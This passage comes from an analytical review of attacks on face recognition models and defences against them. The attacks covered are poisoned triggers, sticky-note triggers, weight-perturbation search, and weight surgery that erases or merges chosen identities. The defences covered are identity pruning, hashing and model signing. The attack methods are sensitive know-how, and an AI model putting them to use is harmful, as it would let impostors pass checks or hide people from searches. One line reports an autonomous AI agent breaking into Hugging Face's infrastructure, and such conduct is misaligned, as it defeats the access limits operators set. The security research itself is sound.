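| FIBA-type pattern | 98.1% | 98.8% | 91.6% | not tested |

(The clean figures for the patch and the wave come from tests of the liveness backdoor, which used fake faces instead of real ones, so the comparison is approximate.)

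The small patch works almost entirely because of the backdoor. With the wave or the FIBA-type pattern, even a clean MobileFaceNet matches most people to one another, and the backdoor adds only a few points. An attacker who can get a large printed pattern past enrolment therefore has little reason to poison the training data, except to use a smaller and less conspicuous trigger.

Isolated tests can be misleading, as they were for the master-face models. When these models were tested alone, the patch worked well as an all-to-one trigger, and MobileFaceNet matched 100% of pairs in which both people carried the patch. In the full system with AENet, the same model matched 2.4% of such pairs, about as many as without the trigger.

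### How lax the tested systems were

Even without a trigger, the clean systems falsely matched about 5% of pairs of different people on average. The rate ranged from 0.8% with IRSE50 to about 14% with RobFaceNet. (The latest version of the paper labels these figures as false rejections. An earlier version labels them as false matches, which fits better, because they stay close to the false match rate for triggers that have no effect.)

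If comparisons were independent, a stranger with no trigger would match somebody in a gallery of 100 people about 99% of the time at a false match rate of 5%. Even at 0.8%, this would happen about 55% of the time, which is too often for the system to be usable for identification.

A stricter threshold would probably make the wave and shifted-landmark triggers less successful, because they work by making faces vaguely similar. The patch might remain more effective, since training moved the embeddings of patched faces towards a single direction. The study doesn't report attack success at strict thresholds, so its survival rates are best treated as upper estimates for a well-configured system.

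Le Roux and colleagues also added a quality check to one system. It offers little protection, since it let through 90% of pictures with the patch, 79% with the FIBA-type pattern and 70% with the wave. They report a survival rate of 51.3% for the patch in this test, which is hard to reconcile with the 19.8% for the same type of system without the check. The liveness model had accepted 20.5% of patched faces without the check, so it could have accepted at most about 23% (20.5/90.3) of those that passed the check, but the paper gives 59.4%. The two tests must have differed in some other way, so the 51.3% survival rate isn't evidence that a quality check helps the attacker.

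### A sticky note in front of a camera

A trigger in a real room never looks exactly as it did in the training data. *Trembling triggers* (2020) pointed out that earlier tests of backdoors in face recognition had kept the trigger identical between training and use, although whether an attack works in practice depends heavily on how sensitive the backdoor is to small differences in the trigger.

Le Roux and colleagues tested a beige sticky note as a trigger. They trained a MobileFaceNet model on faces with pictures of the note added, varying the note's appearance to imitate different conditions. The trigger worked every time on digital pictures. They then photographed ten people holding the note, in nine sessions over two days, and ran the photos through a full face recognition system.

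The survival rate was about 70% when both pictures were taken on the same day and about 20% when they were taken on different days. The team attributes the drop to changes in conditions such as lighting. The lower figure is more relevant to an office door, because the insider enrols once and the attacker usually arrives on a later day. Both figures are imprecise because the test used only ten people and one webcam.

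The trigger also failed when a hand covered two or more of the note's sides, when someone crossed the note out with a pen, and when someone squeezed it so that the light fell unevenly. The trigger seems to depend on clean edges and a large plain surface.

A printed pattern that makes the detector find a face where there is none did better, with a survival rate above 95% when the insider and the attacker both used it. But a guard would see someone holding a sheet of paper up to the camera instead of showing their face. With the printed trigger for shifted landmarks, the detector switched between right and wrong positions, and the team did not calculate a rate.

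### Keeping the trigger out

For embedding models, Le Roux and colleagues recommend large training sets with many people and an upper limit on the number of pictures of each person. Their standard attack altered 5% of the training pictures. They then reduced that share for the small patch and MobileFaceNet:

| Share of training pictures altered | Attack success on seven test sets |
|---|---|
| 1% | 100% |
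| 0.1% | 96–99% |
| 0.05% | 99.5–100% |
| 0.01% | 0.4–4.2% |

Training used batches of 1,024 pictures. When 0.05% of the pictures were altered, about every second batch contained one, and at 0.01% only about every tenth did. The team suspects that the trigger's effect fades between batches that contain an altered picture. The exact limit may therefore differ with another batch size or a more conspicuous trigger.

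The limit on pictures per person works because the attacker files all the altered pictures under one name. In a set of five million pictures, 0.05% is 2,500 pictures. If the developer keeps at most 100 pictures of each person, the attacker's chosen identity makes up no more than 0.002% of the set, well below the share at which the backdoor failed. The standard attack would put 250,000 pictures under one name, which a simple count would reveal.

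The team's other defence, early identity pruning, uses the speed at which a model learns. A plain patch is much easier to learn than the fine differences between faces, so the poisoned identity tends to become the most accurately recognised one early in training. The software keeps track of accuracy for each person in the training data. After every 500 batches it removes the person whom the model recognises best, until it has removed ten. (The published pseudocode selects the lowest accuracy, which contradicts the description and is presumably a slip.)

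In tests with all five designs, this defence removed the poisoned identity early, and the attack success rate was zero after 3,000 batches. It also removed nine innocent people out of thousands, but the models still performed about as well as usual. The defence relies on the trigger being easier to learn than faces, so it may work less well for subtle triggers. It also has to run during training, so it can't help an operator who buys a finished model from a dishonest supplier.

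An operator could run models from several independent suppliers side by side and look for disagreement, since the suppliers are unlikely to have planted the same trigger. Unnervik and colleagues showed that this type of defence works against backdoors that make one particular person match another. Le Roux and colleagues expect it to work against all-to-one backdoors too, but they haven't tested it. The defence requires more computing and at least one model that the operator knows is clean.

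Supervised enrolment, which also guards against FIBA, is cheaper. A backdoor in the embedding model may stay there for years, but an attacker can't use an all-to-one trigger to get in unless someone has enrolled with it. Staff have to keep such objects out of the enrolment picture, including any beside the face. Supervision doesn't help against a backdoored liveness check, where a photograph of an ordinary employee may be enough to get in.

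### Triggers that pass for ordinary features

A guard is less likely to question a beard than a sticky note, so a trigger that looks like part of a person's normal appearance is harder to notice. *FaceHack* (2020) used facial characteristics as triggers. *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) also took this approach, using thick eyebrows, red lips, glasses and beards.

Their attacker supplies a finished model. It is a self-supervised one, meaning that it learned to represent faces from pictures without labels, and the customer adds a small classifier for some task. The attacker starts from a clean model $f$ and continues training it to obtain an altered model $f'$. The main parts of the training objective are

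$$\min_{f'}\;-\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(f'(T(x)),\,f'(r))\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(f'(x),\,f(x))\big]$$

where $T(x)$ is a picture with the trigger drawn on it and $r$ is a reference picture from the class that the attacker wants the model to output. The first term pulls faces with the trigger towards the reference, and the second keeps all other faces where the clean model put them. The attacker never touches the customer's own training data.

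The attack with the eyebrow trigger succeeded in 97.5% to 99.9% of cases across six tests. Chen, Yin and colleagues call the loss of ordinary accuracy negligible. Accuracy was within about 1.3 percentage points of the clean model's in four tests, but it fell by 3 points in another and by 6 points, from 71.5% to 65.5%, in a test on recognising emotions.

Some defences add noise to an incoming picture and look for embeddings that hardly change, because a strong trigger often keeps the output unnaturally stable. One of them, SymND, reduced the success of a simpler version of the attack from about 98% or more to between 1% and 10%. The full version was trained to avoid this stability, and SymND did not reduce its success at all. Another detector, DeDe, caught most of the altered pictures, but at the same setting it also flagged 96% of the harmless ones.

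These numbers are limited evidence about face recognition, because FIDA's classifiers sorted faces by race, emotion and age and did not match identities. The pictures were also only 64 by 64 pixels, and software drew the triggers on them. If someone adapted the method to identity matching, the reference pictures could show a particular employee, and the attacker would no longer need an insider.

Natural triggers would also create a problem for the attacker. Many people have beards or wear red lipstick. If real beards or lipstick activated the backdoor, the system would keep mistaking innocent visitors for the same employee, and somebody would probably notice. If only the drawn version activated it, the attacker would have to reproduce that version convincingly with makeup or a false beard.

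## Searching for altered weights that admit one impostor

An attacker who can edit a finished model can make it err on one person's ordinary face, without a trigger such as a beard or a sticky note. *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (Dumford and Scheirer, 2018; formally published in 2020) is an early demonstration. The impostor shows an unaltered face to a verification system and claims to be an enrolled person (the target). In the paper's illustration, a clean model rejects a picture of the actor Leonardo DiCaprio presented as the football player Tom Brady, and an altered model accepts it.

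### Trial and error on the weights

A search program makes small random changes to a few weights in one layer, tests the altered model on thousands of pictures, and repeats the process many times. It keeps the most useful version and continues from there with other weights.

An altered version is useful if it accepts many of the impostor's pictures as the target and recognizes everyone else almost as accurately as before. Suppose the clean model is 88.7% accurate and accepts 5% of the impostor's pictures. One version accepts 30% of them, but its accuracy on everyone else drops to 86.5%. Another accepts 22%, with an accuracy of 88.0%. Dumford and Scheirer allow accuracy to drop by at most 1.5 percentage points, so the program discards the first version and keeps the second.

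Random changes can work because a small change to the weights moves every embedding a little, in different directions for different faces. Only a few changes bring the impostor's embedding closer to the target's gallery entry.

The attacker needs the model file and photographs of the impostor, the target and many other people, but not the original training data. The search is slow because it does not use gradients, although anyone who has the weights could calculate them. A later method, weight surgery, replaces the search with a direct calculation.

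### How well the search worked

Dumford and Scheirer first tried the idea on handwritten digits, with five digits as authorised users and the other five as strangers. They had some success with almost every combination of layer and "impostor" digit. Changes to the first layer worked best, so they altered only that layer in the face experiments.

The face model was ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on VGGFace2, a large collection of photographs. The researchers enrolled 500 people and stored the average embedding of 100 photographs of each. With the threshold they chose, the unaltered system was 88.7% accurate.

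They ran the search for 150 pairs of impostor and target, with 300 to 400 trials for each pair. Each trial altered 1% of the first layer's weights. In the standard ResNet-50 design, that is about 94 of the model's more than 20 million weights. Each trial required testing the model on about 10,000 pictures, so about 200 trials took 12 to 18 hours on graphics processors. At that rate, a full search for one pair took 18 to 36 hours.

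The table shows how many pairs reached each level of success while accuracy on everyone else stayed within 1.5 points. The last column is the chance that the impostor gets in at least once in three tries, assuming the tries are independent. They rarely are, so the real chance is probably lower.

| Impostor's pictures accepted as the target | Share of pairs | Chance of entry in three tries |
|---|---|---|
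| More than 15% | 38% | at least 39% |
| At least 40% | 15% | at least 78% |
| Up to 75% | a few models | up to 98% |

Sixty-two percent of the pairs failed to reach even the 15% mark. Dumford and Scheirer are confident that some combination of settings would work for any pair, but these results don't establish that.

The 15% mark is also low for such an inaccurate system. If the clean model erred equally often on genuine users and strangers, it already accepted about 11% of strangers' pictures. The search also selects results that are high by chance. Suppose the program tests 300 altered models on 100 pictures of the impostor each, and every model has an 11% chance of accepting any given picture. If the results varied independently, the highest-scoring model would accept about 20 pictures. Dumford and Scheirer describe no test on fresh pictures, so chance may explain some of the results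 just above 15%, but it can't plausibly explain rates of 40% or more.

The accuracy limit is a bigger problem. A loss of 1.5 percentage points is easy to miss in a system that is wrong 11.3% of the time, because it increases the errors by only about an eighth. But border staff would notice the same loss if it fell on genuine travellers. In NIST's comparison of visa and border photographs, it would make the median system reject nearly three times as many of them as before, and the best system nearly twelve times as many.

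The experiment is therefore good evidence that a blind search can plant a backdoor in a weak model, but it does little to show that the same search would go unnoticed in a leading one.

A guard at the door would see nothing odd. But if the system saves a picture at each entry, its log will contain the impostor's face under the target's name. Anyone who compares that picture with one of the target can see that they show different people.

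### Why not edit the gallery instead?

Dumford and Scheirer assume that the attacker has already broken into the computer and has administrative access, which allows changes to anything on it. They consider this assumption reasonable given the state of computer security. They compare the altered model to a rootkit, software that an intruder leaves behind to keep hidden access to a machine.

An intruder with these rights has much simpler options, such as lowering the threshold, changing the program that announces the decision, or editing the gallery. For example, the intruder could replace the target's gallery entry with one midway between the impostor's and the target's embeddings, which would typically have a similarity of about 0.71 with each. At a threshold of 0.6, that entry could admit both people, and nobody else's entry would change. This takes a single calculation and should work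 far more reliably than a day-long search that usually fails.

One reason to alter the model instead of the threshold or the gallery is that the change is harder to detect. An administrator can read a threshold, and gallery software may record who changed which entry. But nobody can tell whether a weight is right by looking at it, and a routine accuracy test may miss an error that affects one pair of people.

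This is only partly convincing. A gallery changes whenever somebody enrols, so one more edit may not stand out. A model file in service should stay the same for months, so a change to it is easier to catch if the operator checks the file.

An altered model may also outlast a doctored gallery entry. If the target enrols again, the new photograph replaces the doctored entry, but the altered model would probably still match the impostor to the target. Dumford and Scheirer didn't test this. They also don't say whether they recomputed the gallery with the altered model, which could change the result.

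The best reason for an attacker to alter the model instead of the gallery is that model files are shared. An intruder at one office can edit only that office's gallery, but an altered file on a download site can reach every operator who uses it, without the attacker needing access to their computers. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, list altered model files among the main routes for backdoors and note that such changes can survive later training or compression.

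People also adapt shared models to make new ones. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a leading site for sharing them, and found sprawling families of models made this way.

But Dumford and Scheirer's edit is badly suited to this route. It works for one impostor and one target, so the target has to be enrolled at a door the impostor wants to get through. They also didn't test whether the edit survives further training. The objection still holds for an intruder who already controls the computer behind a particular door, and editing the gallery is usually the better attack in that case.

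### Hashes and signatures

As a defence, Dumford and Scheirer suggest regularly computing a cryptographic hash of the model file and comparing it with a known good value. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. The chance that a given altered file produces the same number as the original is about 1 in $2^{256}$, or 1 in $10^{77}$, even if only one weight has changed. The check takes seconds for a typical face model, and it detects a change to 94 weights as reliably as a change to all of them, even if the model's accuracy is unchanged.

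An intruder with administrative access may be able to tamper with the check, so the operator should keep the known good hash on another machine and run the comparison from there. Dumford and Scheirer also worry that some models randomise their weights during use and would never match their hash. This is a smaller problem than they suggest, because such models normally randomise the weights in memory and don't change the file.

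An operator who downloads a model also needs to know that the reference hash is genuine. A digital signature ties the hash to the model's developer, who signs it with a secret private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who breaks into the download site can alter the model but can't sign the altered version in the developer's name.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes one such break-in. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models. Users could have checked this themselves for any model that its developer had signed.

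Tools made for signing models are recent. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. In the announcement, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) pointed out that sites such as Hugging Face did not show whether an uploaded model matched the one its developer had trained.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard signature format that followed in June. The format lists the hash of every file in a model and puts one signature over the whole list. For face recognition this is better than signing the weights alone, because the alignment settings or the threshold may be in a separate configuration file.

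Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group. OpenSSF also reports a successful experiment with signed models on Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models.

Earlier figures suggest that developers sign far more often when signatures are required. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined 2.02 million updates to Hugging Face models from 2023. Developers had signed about 1,240 of them, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. On Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires signatures, 97.1% of files had one, although roughly a quarter of the signatures were not valid. These figures predate the new format, so they don't measure its use.

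Model signatures rely on cryptography, some of which may need replacing. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased AI models, their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the affected methods, so it is unclear whether model signatures are at risk. They said that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

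Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum methods faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anyone installing cameras meant to last ten years should make sure the system can switch to another signature method.

### What a hash cannot show

A matching hash shows that the file is the one the operator approved. If somebody altered the model before the operator approved it, every later hash check will still pass. A valid signature doesn't help if the signer is dishonest. The compromised supplier in Le Roux and colleagues' study could sign a backdoored model like any other product. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature guarantees neither performance nor robustness.

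A dishonest employee could alter a model even if the developer is honest. CoSAI notes that this could happen between the end of training and publication, and recommends signing the model at both points. An unexplained difference between the two hashes would show that the model changed in that interval. The check would not detect an insider's interference during training.

A different hash doesn't prove an attack either. The hash also changes when a developer retrains the model on pictures from a new camera, converts it to another format or rounds the weights to save memory. An operator who treats every mismatch as an emergency will soon start to ignore them, so each legitimate version needs its own hash and signature. If a mismatch is unexplained, the operator should restore the approved file and find out who changed it.

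A record of origin makes such explanations easier to check. In CoSAI's scheme, a named party signs a statement of how a model was made and from what inputs, such as an earlier model and a set of training pictures. If a model later turns out to be compromised, the operator can use these records to trace the problem to an earlier model or dataset and find which other models share it. But a supplier can sign a false statement, and the customer's main remedy is to stop trusting that supplier.

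CoSAI recommends checking the signature just before the computer loads the model, since a check at download can't detect later changes. Even this check would miss a change made only in the computer's memory, which leaves the file and its hash intact.

The operator therefore has to test how the model treats faces before approving a new version, but an attack on one pair of people is hard to find this way. A computer can quickly compare all 124,750 pairs among 500 enrolled people, but the impostor is probably not enrolled, so none of those comparisons would include the one face that the altered model wrongly accepts.

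## Weight surgery: making a model err on chosen people

Dumford and Scheirer's search can take more than a day for each pair of people, and it usually fails. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) replaced the search with a direct calculation they call weight surgery. It can make a model fail to recognise one chosen person (shattering) or treat two chosen people as the same person (merging). The targeted people wear nothing special, and the model still recognises almost everybody else.

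### What the attacker has

The attacker has the model file and some photographs of the people to target, but can't influence the model's training. They don't know who will be in the gallery or what threshold the operator will set, and they can't control the pictures that cameras take later. Zehavi and colleagues also let the attacker change only the last layer, and don't let them add to the model's design, use photographs of anyone else or run any training.

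In most embedding models, the last layer is a single matrix. The earlier layers reduce the picture to a list of numbers, and the matrix turns that list into the embedding. In the open version of FaceNet that Zehavi and colleagues used, the matrix turns 1,792 numbers into 512, so it holds about 918,000 weights. Models rarely have a non-linear step after this layer, so a change to the matrix acts directly on the embedding.

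Changing only this layer also makes the edit easier to disguise. Developers who adapt a public model to their needs often retrain just the last layer, a practice known as fine-tuning. An attacker could download a popular model, edit it and upload the result as a version fine-tuned for, say, dim corridors. A hash check would show that the file differs from the original, but customers expect a fine-tuned model to differ. Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026) raise this problem with hashes in *WIP*, a paper on detecting weight surgery, and add that an attacker could time the edit to coincide with a routine model update.

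In his 2023 blog post *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier called this "a weird attack" because the attacker has access to the system's internals. However, an attacker who publishes a fine-tuned model doesn't need to break into anything.

Shattering suits this route better than Dumford and Scheirer's edit because it makes a person hard to recognise in every system that uses the edited file. But the attacker can't choose who uses the file. A small firm might build a door lock around a stranger's fine-tuned model, but a border agency that buys from a leading vendor is unlikely to use one. To reach the border agency's system, the attacker would probably need an accomplice there or at the vendor. An intelligence agency might have such access, and one reader of Schneier's blog suggested it as an attacker that would want to keep its undercover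 staff out of police searches.

Zehavi and colleagues don't report what happens if a customer fine-tunes the edited model again. The earlier layers are intact and still carry the information that separates the targeted people from others, so retraining the last layer could undo the edit.

### Shattering one person

A good model gives all of Anna's pictures embeddings that point in roughly the same direction. Let $v$ be their average direction, scaled to length 1. Each embedding $y$ then has a part along $v$, which her pictures share, and a remainder that varies with pose, lighting and expression. Shattering removes the shared part:

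$$y'=y-(v\cdot y)\,v$$

This operation is a projection, like a shadow at noon that keeps an object's outline but loses its height. A projection multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix. The last layer is already a matrix, so the two can be combined into one matrix of the same size. The edited model therefore has the same design as the original and runs just as fast.

Suppose embeddings have three numbers, Anna's average direction is (0, 0, 1), and two of her pictures give (0.3, 0, 0.954) and (0, 0.3, 0.954). Both embeddings have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.954², or about 0.91 (an angle of about 24 degrees). They match easily at a threshold of 0.6.

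Removing the part along (0, 0, 1) leaves (0.3, 0, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0), which are 90 degrees apart and so have a cosine similarity of 0. They are much shorter than before, but cosine similarity ignores length. The system now compares only the differences between Anna's pictures, as if they identified her.

In three dimensions, some pairs would still match. For example, a picture at (0.29, 0.08, 0.954) becomes (0.29, 0.08, 0), which points almost the same way as (0.3, 0, 0). But an embedding of 512 numbers leaves 511 dimensions for the remainders, and random directions in that many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

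Shattering should work even if the operator computed the gallery before the edit. Anna's old entry still contains the shared part, but her new embeddings have no component in that direction, so only the remainders contribute to the similarity.

Zehavi and colleagues describe two uses of weight surgery. In an anonymity attack, a wanted person walks past a camera and the system doesn't find their record. In an unlinkability attack, the system fails to match pictures of the same person from two street cameras, whether or not anyone knows who that person is. Fawkes, an earlier tool that adds faint perturbations to the photographs people post online, doesn't prevent such matching, because ordinary pictures from two cameras still resemble each other.

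A shattered person also fails checks they want to pass. If Anna's passport gate uses the edited model, it will probably reject her and send her to an officer. Shattering is therefore much more useful for avoiding a face search than for getting through a door.

### Why other people are barely affected

The projection acts on everybody's embeddings, but a stranger's embedding has very little along Anna's direction. Suppose two pictures of the same stranger have similarity $c$, and each has a component $h$ along $v$. The projection subtracts $h^2$ from their dot product and from the squared length of each, so the new similarity is

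$$c'=\frac{c-h^2}{1-h^2}$$

For a random direction in 512 dimensions, $h^2$ averages 1/512. A similarity of 0.7 then becomes 0.6994, which almost never changes a decision. For Anna's two pictures, $h^2$ and $c$ are both 0.91, so the formula gives a similarity of 0.

People who resemble Anna are more affected. If her sister's embeddings have a component of 0.5 along Anna's direction, then $h^2$ is 0.25, and a similarity of 0.7 between two pictures of the sister drops to 0.6. At a threshold of 0.6, some of the sister's genuine matches would probably start to fail. An accuracy test on randomly chosen strangers would not reveal this. Zehavi and colleagues measured the effect on other people in general, not on those who look like the target.

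### Merging two people

Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the average directions of Anna and Ben, both of length 1. Merging removes the difference between them, $d=v_1-v_2$. With $m$ as the midpoint, the two directions are

$$v_1=m+\tfrac12 d,\qquad v_2=m-\tfrac12 d$$

Because $v_1$ and $v_2$ have the same length, $m$ is perpendicular to $d$. Removing the component along $d$ therefore leaves $m$ unchanged and turns both people's directions into $m$. If Anna's direction is (1, 0, 0) and Ben's is (0, 1, 0), both become (0.5, 0.5, 0), and their similarity rises from 0 to 1.

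Individual pictures match less closely than the averages do. Suppose two pictures of the same person typically have a similarity of $c$ before the edit, and their remainders are at right angles to each other and to both average directions. Then the shared part of each embedding has squared length $c$, and the remainder has squared length $1-c$.

Since two people's directions are usually almost perpendicular, their midpoint is only about 0.71 long. The projection shortens the shared part to 0.71 of its length, which halves its square, but leaves the remainder as long as before. The similarity between a picture of Anna and one of Ben is then

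$$\frac{c/2}{c/2+(1-c)}=\frac{c}{2-c}$$

With $c=0.7$, this is 0.54, which is too low to match at a threshold of 0.6. Two pictures of Anna would also have a similarity of 0.54, so her own pictures might stop matching each other. The merged group is wider than either original group because the differences between pictures now make up a larger part of each embedding.

Zehavi and colleagues correct this by stretching the space along the merged direction. Stretching by a factor of about 1.41, the inverse of 0.71, restores the length of the shared part and brings the similarity back to 0.7. A stronger stretch would pull the merged group closer together but distort other people's embeddings more.

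Zehavi and colleagues improved the merging method in their June 2024 revision of the paper. In the first version, from January 2023, the edited model matched pictures of the actors Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson in 91.51% of comparisons, according to the abstract that Schneier on Security quoted. In the revised version, it matched them in 98.47%.

Once their identities are merged, Ben can pass as Anna and Anna as Ben. Both should still pass as themselves, so neither has a reason to complain. Ben could use Anna's passport at an automated gate. A network of street cameras might also record Ben as being where Anna was, which could give him a false alibi. Merging people who look as different as Freeman and Johansson is useful only where no person checks the match.

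Merging is less reliable if the gallery entries were made before the edit. The shared part of a new embedding lies along the midpoint, 45 degrees from Anna's old direction. In the example, the similarity between Anna's old entry and a new picture of either person is about 0.7 × 0.71, or 0.49. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would reject both Ben and Anna.

Zehavi and colleagues used the edited model to compute both embeddings in each comparison. This matches their scenario, in which a customer installs the edited model before enrolling anybody. Their results do not show how well merging would work for an intruder who edits the model in a running system, which already stores embeddings from the original model.

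### Tests on FaceNet

Zehavi and colleagues tested two versions of FaceNet, one trained on VGGFace2 and the other on CASIA-WebFace, another collection of face photographs. They measured benign accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and on SLLFW, a harder variant that replaces LFW's 3,000 pairs of different people with pairs who look alike.

The targeted people came from a separate collection of celebrity photographs. The attack used nine-tenths of each person's photographs, and the researchers tested it on the rest. Each row of the table gives averages over 100 attacks of each kind with randomly chosen targets. Shattering succeeds when the model classifies two pictures of the same person as different people, and merging succeeds when it matches a picture of one target with a picture of the other.

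| Trained on | Tested on | Clean accuracy | Accuracy after shattering | Shattering success | Accuracy after merging | Merging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2 | LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace | LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2 | SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace | SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

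The drop from 99.35% to 99.32% is about two extra errors in 6,000 comparisons. No operator would spot an attack from such a small drop, and in two cases the edited model was slightly more accurate than the clean one.

The test set affects the success rates because the researchers used it to set the threshold. SLLFW's lookalikes require a stricter threshold to avoid too many false matches. This makes merging succeed less often and shattering more often, since more pairs of the target's pictures fall below the threshold.

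Zehavi and colleagues also tried cases they expected to be difficult. They shattered each of the ten celebrities with the most photographs, including Leonardo DiCaprio and Emma Watson, assuming the model would recognise these people best. Success rates ranged from 97.02% to 98.31%. They also merged four pairs of people who look very different, such as Rihanna and Jeff Bezos, with a success rate of at least 98.14% for every pair.

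These four pairs did better than the random pairs, which averaged 94.82%. The geometry suggests that how well two people merge depends less on whether they look alike than on how consistent the model's embeddings are for each of them. Very famous people may also appear in the training data, which would tend to make their embeddings more consistent.

The attack needs only photographs of the targets, but in the experiments the attacker typically had around 150 of each target, from the celebrity collection of about 17,500 photographs of 105 people. Zehavi and colleagues don't report results with fewer.

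A rough calculation suggests that far fewer photographs could be enough for shattering. With $c=0.7$ and an average of five photographs, the estimated direction would be about 16 degrees off, and the similarity between two new pictures of the target would be about 0.16 instead of 0, still well below common thresholds. But five photographs from the same event would share a background, lighting and hairstyle, so their average could represent later pictures poorly.

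### The comparison with the earlier search

Zehavi and colleagues compare merging's 94.82% success rate with an average of about 37% for Dumford and Scheirer's search, but the settings are too different for the ratio to mean much.

The 37% appears to be an average over only the pairs that reached Dumford and Scheirer's 15% mark. If so, it leaves out most of the pairs they tried, and the average over all pairs would be lower. But false matches are easier to produce in a system as inaccurate as theirs. Their system also compared each new picture with an average of many enrolled photographs, whereas Zehavi and colleagues compared single pictures.

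Weight surgery is still the stronger method. Its average covers every attempted pair, and it changes accuracy on other people much less than Dumford and Scheirer allowed.

### Several edits in one model

Two attackers could edit the same model without knowing about each other, and the second can treat it as if it were clean. If one has shattered Anna and the other then shatters Carl, an unrelated person, the second edit removes a direction nearly perpendicular to Anna's. Her remainders hardly change, so her pictures still don't match each other.

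Zehavi and colleagues contrast this with backdoors that attackers install by training. Further training tends to make a network forget what it learned earlier, so a second attacker who retrains the model may erase the first attacker's backdoor.

The edits can interfere if they involve the same person. If one attacker merges Anna with Ben and another later shatters Anna, the second edit would shatter Ben too, because it removes the direction they now share. Merging Anna with Ben and then Ben with Carl should make all three match one another.

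Zehavi and colleagues also shattered ten unrelated celebrities in one model. The success rate for each person was between 96.39% and 97.81%, at most 1.01 points lower than when only that person was shattered. Accuracy on other people fell from 99.35% to 98.87%, which raised the number of errors in 6,000 comparisons by about three-quarters, from 39 to 68. An operator who knew the clean model's score might notice the drop. When all four pairs were merged in one model, merging succeeded in 97.91% to 99.07% of comparisons, and accuracy fell to 98.98%.

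Khan and colleagues repeated the attacks on FaceNet with more targets. Merging 40 pairs reduced benign accuracy from 99.8% to 89.8%, which would make the model obviously faulty. Shattering 40 people reduced it by only about three percentage points, but when they shattered a much larger number, some of the targets' pictures began to match again. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed therefore has to choose a small number of people, which is enough to hide a few fugitives but not everybody in a large organisation.

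### From single comparisons to a working system

The success rates count single comparisons between two pictures, but a working system may make many comparisons for one person. After shattering, 2.59% of comparisons between the target's pictures still led to a match on LFW. If the gallery holds ten pictures of the target and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a new picture matches at least one of them is

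$$1-0.9741^{10}\approx 0.23$$

or 23%. With ten independent frames from a video, it would be 93%. Both figures are probably too high, because such comparisons are not really independent. Still, a small chance of a match for each comparison can add up quickly for a wanted person who passes many cameras.

Repeated comparisons help an impostor. On SLLFW, merging succeeded in 77.48% of comparisons for the better model. If three attempts were independent, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. But if two people merge badly, every attempt may fail, and the average success rate doesn't show how many such pairs there are.

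The thresholds in these tests were also much looser than those in NIST's border tests. Zehavi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy on most of the test pairs. If the errors on LFW were split evenly between false matches and false non-matches, the false match rate was about 1 in 150. For visa and border photographs, NIST uses a rate of 1 in a million, which LFW is far too small to measure.

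A stricter threshold should make shattering more effective. With the SLLFW threshold, only 0.52% of comparisons between a shattered person's pictures produced a match. With ten gallery pictures, the chance of at least one match would then be about 5% instead of 23%, again assuming independence.

The effect of a stricter threshold on merging depends on how similar the merged pictures are to each other, compared with pictures of one real person. In the simplified calculation, stretching makes them equally similar, so a threshold that accepts most genuine users would also accept most impostors. The tests were less favourable to the attacker. Assuming errors were evenly divided, the better model accepted about 99% of genuine pairs and 95% of merged pairs at the LFW threshold, and 95% and 77% at the SLLFW threshold.

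The gap widens from about 5 points to 17 and could widen further at a false match rate of 1 in a million. But a model with more consistent embeddings than FaceNet's might give merged pictures a higher similarity, so merging might still work against a leading system despite the poor results on SLLFW.

### Models that use fewer dimensions

The argument that strangers are barely affected depends on embeddings being spread evenly over all 512 dimensions, and there were early signs that FaceNet's are not. *Do Not Return Similarity* (2019) reports that a version with 128 dimensions was only 1% better than one with 64, and that versions with 256 and 512 were less accurate.

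The loss of accuracy after many edits also suggests an uneven spread. If embeddings filled 512 dimensions evenly, shattering 40 people would remove about 8% of a stranger's squared length, and a similarity of 0.7 between two of the stranger's pictures would fall only to 0.67. If embeddings filled only 64 dimensions, that similarity would fall to 0.2, and most genuine matches would fail. Khan and colleagues measured a loss of three points, which is more than an even spread over 512 dimensions would cause but far less than 64 dimensions would.

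Uneven embeddings can also leave a shattered person recognisable. At a threshold of 0.35, two random directions practically never match in 512 dimensions, but they match about 0.2% of the time in 64 dimensions and about 6% in 20. FaceNet's remaining match rate of 2.59% on LFW would be very hard to explain if the remainders were random in 511 dimensions. They probably share some structure, for instance because several photographs of a celebrity come from the same event.

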